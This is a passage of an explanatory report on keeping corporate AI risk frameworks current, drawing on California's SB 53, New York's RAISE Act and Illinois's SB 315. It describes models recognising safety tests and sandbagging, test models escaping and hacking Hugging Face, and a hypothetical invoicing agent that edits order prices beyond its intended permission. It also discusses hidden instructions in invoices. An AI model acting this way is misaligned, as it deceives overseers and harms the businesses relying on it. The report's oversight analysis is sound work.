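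KPMG's quarterly review of outputs would help here, provided the sample comes from real work, because real work contains fewer signs of a test for the model to detect. The IIA's advice to keep testing after a system goes live would help for the same reason. Neither was written with this problem in mind, and a company could follow both using artificial test cases. The drawback of reviewing real work is that the company finds harm only after it has happened.

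Rules for developers deal with the problem more directly. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) commits signatories to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately performing badly. That would include underperformance that would not show up in a log of permitted actions. A bank that rents a model can't run most checks for such deception, because they require access to the model's training or internal workings. It can ask the developer how often the model appeared to recognise its safety tests and whether its behaviour changed when it did, but neither KPMG's guide nor the IIA's checklist tells it to do so.

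## How can a framework keep up with changing models?

The early frameworks went out of date mainly because their controls relied on beliefs about AI that nobody had written down, such as the belief that a system has one task. Adding today's risks to the list would not fix this, because the models will change again. Five changes to how companies write and use frameworks would help more:

- Write down what the framework assumes a system can and can't do, with a sign that would show each assumption to be false.
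- Review the framework when a model or its abilities change, as well as once a year.
- Check incidents at other companies against the company's own controls.
- Start with controls that work whatever task the system is doing.
- Put dates on risk forecasts and score them later.

State laws already require the developers of the most powerful models to adopt versions of some of these ideas. MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, noted that California's law targets developers and not the businesses that use their tools. Most companies would therefore have to adopt the ideas voluntarily.

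### Assumptions that can turn out false

Each entry on the list needs an assumption about the system, the controls that depend on that assumption, and an observable sign that the assumption is wrong. The manager who owns the system would write the entries, the risk team would challenge them, and internal auditors would check that somebody was watching for the signs. Planners at the RAND Corporation developed a similar method for the US Army around 1990 and called the signs "signposts".

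People find it hard to list assumptions they don't know they are making, so it helps to start from a control and work out what must be true for it to succeed. KPMG's fixed test scripts worked only if the same input always gave the same result. If an auditor had written down that assumption in 2018, and noted that two runs with different results would disprove it, ten minutes with a language model would have been enough to see that the scripts needed changing. The auditor would not have learned about invented court cases this way, but would have known to run each test more than once.

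KPMG now warns on its British website that AI can "drift over time away from acceptable boundaries". A company can detect such drift only if it has written the boundaries down.

Developers of the most powerful models use capability thresholds in much the same way. A capability threshold is an ability that a developer decides in advance would make its current safeguards inadequate. The developer tests each new model for that ability and adds safeguards if the model has it. Anthropic set one such threshold before it had a model that might cross it. It later applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, which is good evidence that the method can work.

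The weak point is that the developer chooses both the threshold and the test. A model that can detect when it is being tested may also seem to fall short of a threshold it has crossed.

### Reviews when a model changes

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers of "frontier models", meaning broadly capable models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe their capability thresholds and "any criteria that trigger updates". These developers must review the framework at least once a year and publish summaries of their risk assessments whenever they release a new or substantially modified model.

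New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat most of this wording. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

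| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
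| First yearly summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A yearly review is too slow by itself. If a company reviews its customer-service system every January and its supplier replaces the model in February, May, August and November, the review will miss the first three new models entirely. The fourth will have been in use for about two months before it is reviewed.

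A company that rents its models needs other triggers for review too, because an old model can gain abilities when someone gives it a new tool or finds a better way to prompt it. Workable triggers would be a new model version, a new tool or permission, a newly published ability or attack, and a serious incident. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of new versions, and the system's owner should be responsible for starting the review.

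If the publishers of the early frameworks had used such triggers, ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would have set off a review, and some of them might have covered confabulation much sooner. But a review can still miss a risk, as the IIA's review missed confabulation nine months after the launch. The IIA would have had a better chance of catching it with a list of its assumptions, including its 2017 belief that machines are perfectly repeatable.

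Developers also have to follow their frameworks. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including assessments of "loss of control" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In California only the attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer breaks its framework, and a $1 million penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

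### Incidents at other companies

Someone on the risk or security team can read new incident reports once a month and check whether the company has a system with similar access. If it does, they can identify which control would have prevented the incident and when someone last tested it. Most reports would take a few minutes to dismiss.

PocketOS could have learned from Replit's accident, which happened nine months before its own, because the same limit on access would have prevented both deletions. Of the risks the early frameworks missed, learning from past accidents would most clearly have caught hateful content, because Tay's failure was public more than a year before the first of the six frameworks.

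The state reporting systems will not help companies much with this. Incident reports are confidential in all three states, and the yearly summaries will be anonymous. The definition of a critical safety incident is also very narrow. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided this fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

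That decision is understandable given the text of the law, because a model can break into another company without causing an incident that the law covers. An incident counts if it causes death or injury, or if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. It also counts if the model deceived its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

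OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in and then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information. It is also rewriting its own safety rules because of the incident, and a framework should require this kind of review.

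California will find it harder to revise its definitions. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Those recommendations cover only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition that excluded the Hugging Face break-in. New York and Illinois did better because the officials who write their yearly incident summaries can recommend changes to any part of the law.

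According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information. Narayan (2026) suggested in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help regulators, but other companies would still depend on the press, security researchers and whatever developers choose to publish.

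### Controls that work for any task

KPMG's 2018 advice on bots included access limits, logs, an emergency stop and a named owner. A company can require these controls as a minimum for every AI system before it considers particular risks. The IT department would set the permissions and keep the logs and emergency stop where the agent can't change them. Internal auditors would then test the controls by trying to open a forbidden file from the agent's account and stopping the agent halfway through a job.

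These controls are the best protection against risks that nobody has thought of. For example, a company that gave its assistant little access would have lost little to a prompt injection, even if the company had never heard of that kind of attack. The controls do almost nothing against false answers, since an agent with perfectly chosen permissions can still invent a reference in a report.

The state laws include parts of this minimum for developers. New York requires each large developer to name three contacts. In Illinois, auditors will assess whether a developer has put senior people in charge of its controls and given them enough authority. New York's governor has said the state could require an AI "kill switch", as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office was only getting its first full-time employee when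 that article appeared in September, which suggests the state had few people for the work. The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Forecasts that someone scores

A forecast that someone can score needs a date, a probability and an event that two people would agree had happened. The risk team could write ten a year, and internal audit could score them. A common method is the Brier score. For a forecast with probability p, it is

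(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose the bank with the language model in its lending office makes three forecasts for the coming year. It gives a 90% chance that an employee will paste customer data into an unapproved chatbot, a 30% chance that the supplier will change the model without notice, and a 20% chance that hidden instructions in a loan application will alter a summary. The first two happen and the third, as far as the bank knows, does not. The scores are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, an average of 0.18. Three forecasts are too few to show whether the bank is good at this, but the 0.49 is a reason to reconsider how much it trusts its supplier.

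ISACA could have used this method by planning to score its members' 2018 predictions when they came due in early 2023. The scoring would have given it an obvious chance to notice the threats its white paper had left out.

There is some evidence that people can improve at forecasting. In a tournament that an American intelligence agency funded from 2011, less than an hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy by 6 to 11%. Most questions were about world politics over the following months, so the gain may be smaller for AI, where five-year forecasts have often been wrong about dates.

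### An agent in the invoicing system

A hypothetical wholesaler receives 3,000 invoices a month. In March it gives an agent access to its invoicing system. The agent reads each invoice, finds the purchase order and enters the payment. If the invoice matches the order and the amount is below £5,000, the system pays automatically that night. If they don't match, the agent sends a query to a clerk. The agent is also allowed to correct delivery dates in purchase orders, but the software has only one permission for editing orders, so the agent can change prices too.

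In September the supplier replaces the model with one that is more capable and more likely to finish a job without help. When an invoice for £4,800 arrives against an order for £4,200, the new model changes the order to £4,800 and the payment goes out, whereas the old model would have sent a query.

Under a fixed checklist, the firm repeats the same checks after the change, as KPMG recommended in 2018. The agent has a named owner, its own account, a working log and a stop button. It needs permission to edit orders, so the access review finds nothing wrong. The firm chose its 300 test invoices to check how accurately the agent reads, so they all have matching orders. The score on these invoices rises from 97% to 99%, and every paid invoice matches its order, so the new model appears to be an improvement.

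**The assumption-based review.** The owner has kept a short list since March:

| Assumption | What depends on it | Sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends mismatches to a clerk | Automatic payment below £5,000 | A day without queries |
| The agent changes only delivery dates | The check that invoices match orders | A changed price or quantity in the log |
| The agent ignores instructions in invoices | Payment to the right bank account | A planted invoice gets the account changed |
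| The clerk can stop a payment in time | The emergency stop | The agent can pay before the nightly run |

The supplier's notice of the new model triggers a review, which goes roughly like this:

1. The firm leaves the old model in place and runs the new one on a copy of last month's invoices, with no ability to pay.
2. The owner compares what the two models did, as well as their results. The old model sent 120 queries. The new one sent 10 and changed the prices in 110 orders.
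3. The first two assumptions are therefore false. At an average overcharge of £150, the changes would have cost £16,500 in a month.
4. The IT department replaces the editing permission with a form that accepts only a delivery date.
5. Testers plant invoices with hidden instructions, many times and in different wordings, and try the emergency stop.
6. The firm repeats the trial, then switches models with a £500 limit on automatic payments for the first two weeks.

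Even without notice from the supplier, the firm would have had a warning, because the number of queries fell. The old model sent queries about 4% of invoices, so the chance of a day with no queries among 150 invoices was 0.96¹⁵⁰, or about 0.2%. The new model sends none on most days. A clerk who knew that a day without queries suggested a change in the model could have raised the alarm the first time it happened.

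The comparison of actions would probably have exposed the changed prices even if nobody had listed that assumption. It would be much less useful for finding rare faults, because an error that affects one invoice in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000 invoices. The developer's published report on the new model would not help much either, since the state laws require it to cover intended uses and catastrophic risks, not how the model handles a wholesaler's invoices.

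### Stable criteria, cost and speculation

Auditors who object that they can't test against a changing list can test the procedure for keeping it, which can stay the same. They can check every year whether the wholesaler's owner started a review within, say, five working days of the supplier's notice, and whether anyone looked for the signs.

Illinois has chosen a similar arrangement for developers. From 2028, an independent auditor will check each year whether a large developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer may change its framework as models change, but must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement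 as a move from transparency to verification.

No one has yet carried out such an audit. The arrangement also encourages developers to set lenient thresholds, because these are easier to meet and developers are penalized for breaking their promises. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair reason to let developers write their own thresholds, provided that someone outside the company also judges whether the thresholds are any good.

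Constant review would take a lot of time if every change led to a full review. If a company has 40 AI systems and a full review takes five days, reviewing them all once a year takes 200 days. Spending half a day on each system at each of four model changes takes 80 days. If one check in eight finds a false assumption and leads to a full review, those 20 reviews add 100 days, for a total of 180. At one in four, the total is 280. Checking at each model change therefore takes about as much time as annual review or somewhat more, though systems that use the same model can share some of the tests. A small firm that can't spare the time should give its agents less access, which also leaves it with fewer assumptions to check.

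If a framework allows speculation, forecasters may list every danger they can imagine. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in an analysis for the California Assembly, says that early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. A company can limit the list by requiring each entry to have an expiry date and a decision that depends on that entry.

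Scoring also discourages exaggeration. Suppose a risk team lists 20 unlikely dangers and one of them happens. The team's average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.25 if it gave each danger a 50% chance, and 0.0475 if it gave each 5%. Scores are less useful for the rarest disasters, because a few years of results aren't enough to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. For those, a better reason to keep an entry is that somebody can explain how the harm would happen, as Amodei and colleagues did for systems that pursue the wrong goal.
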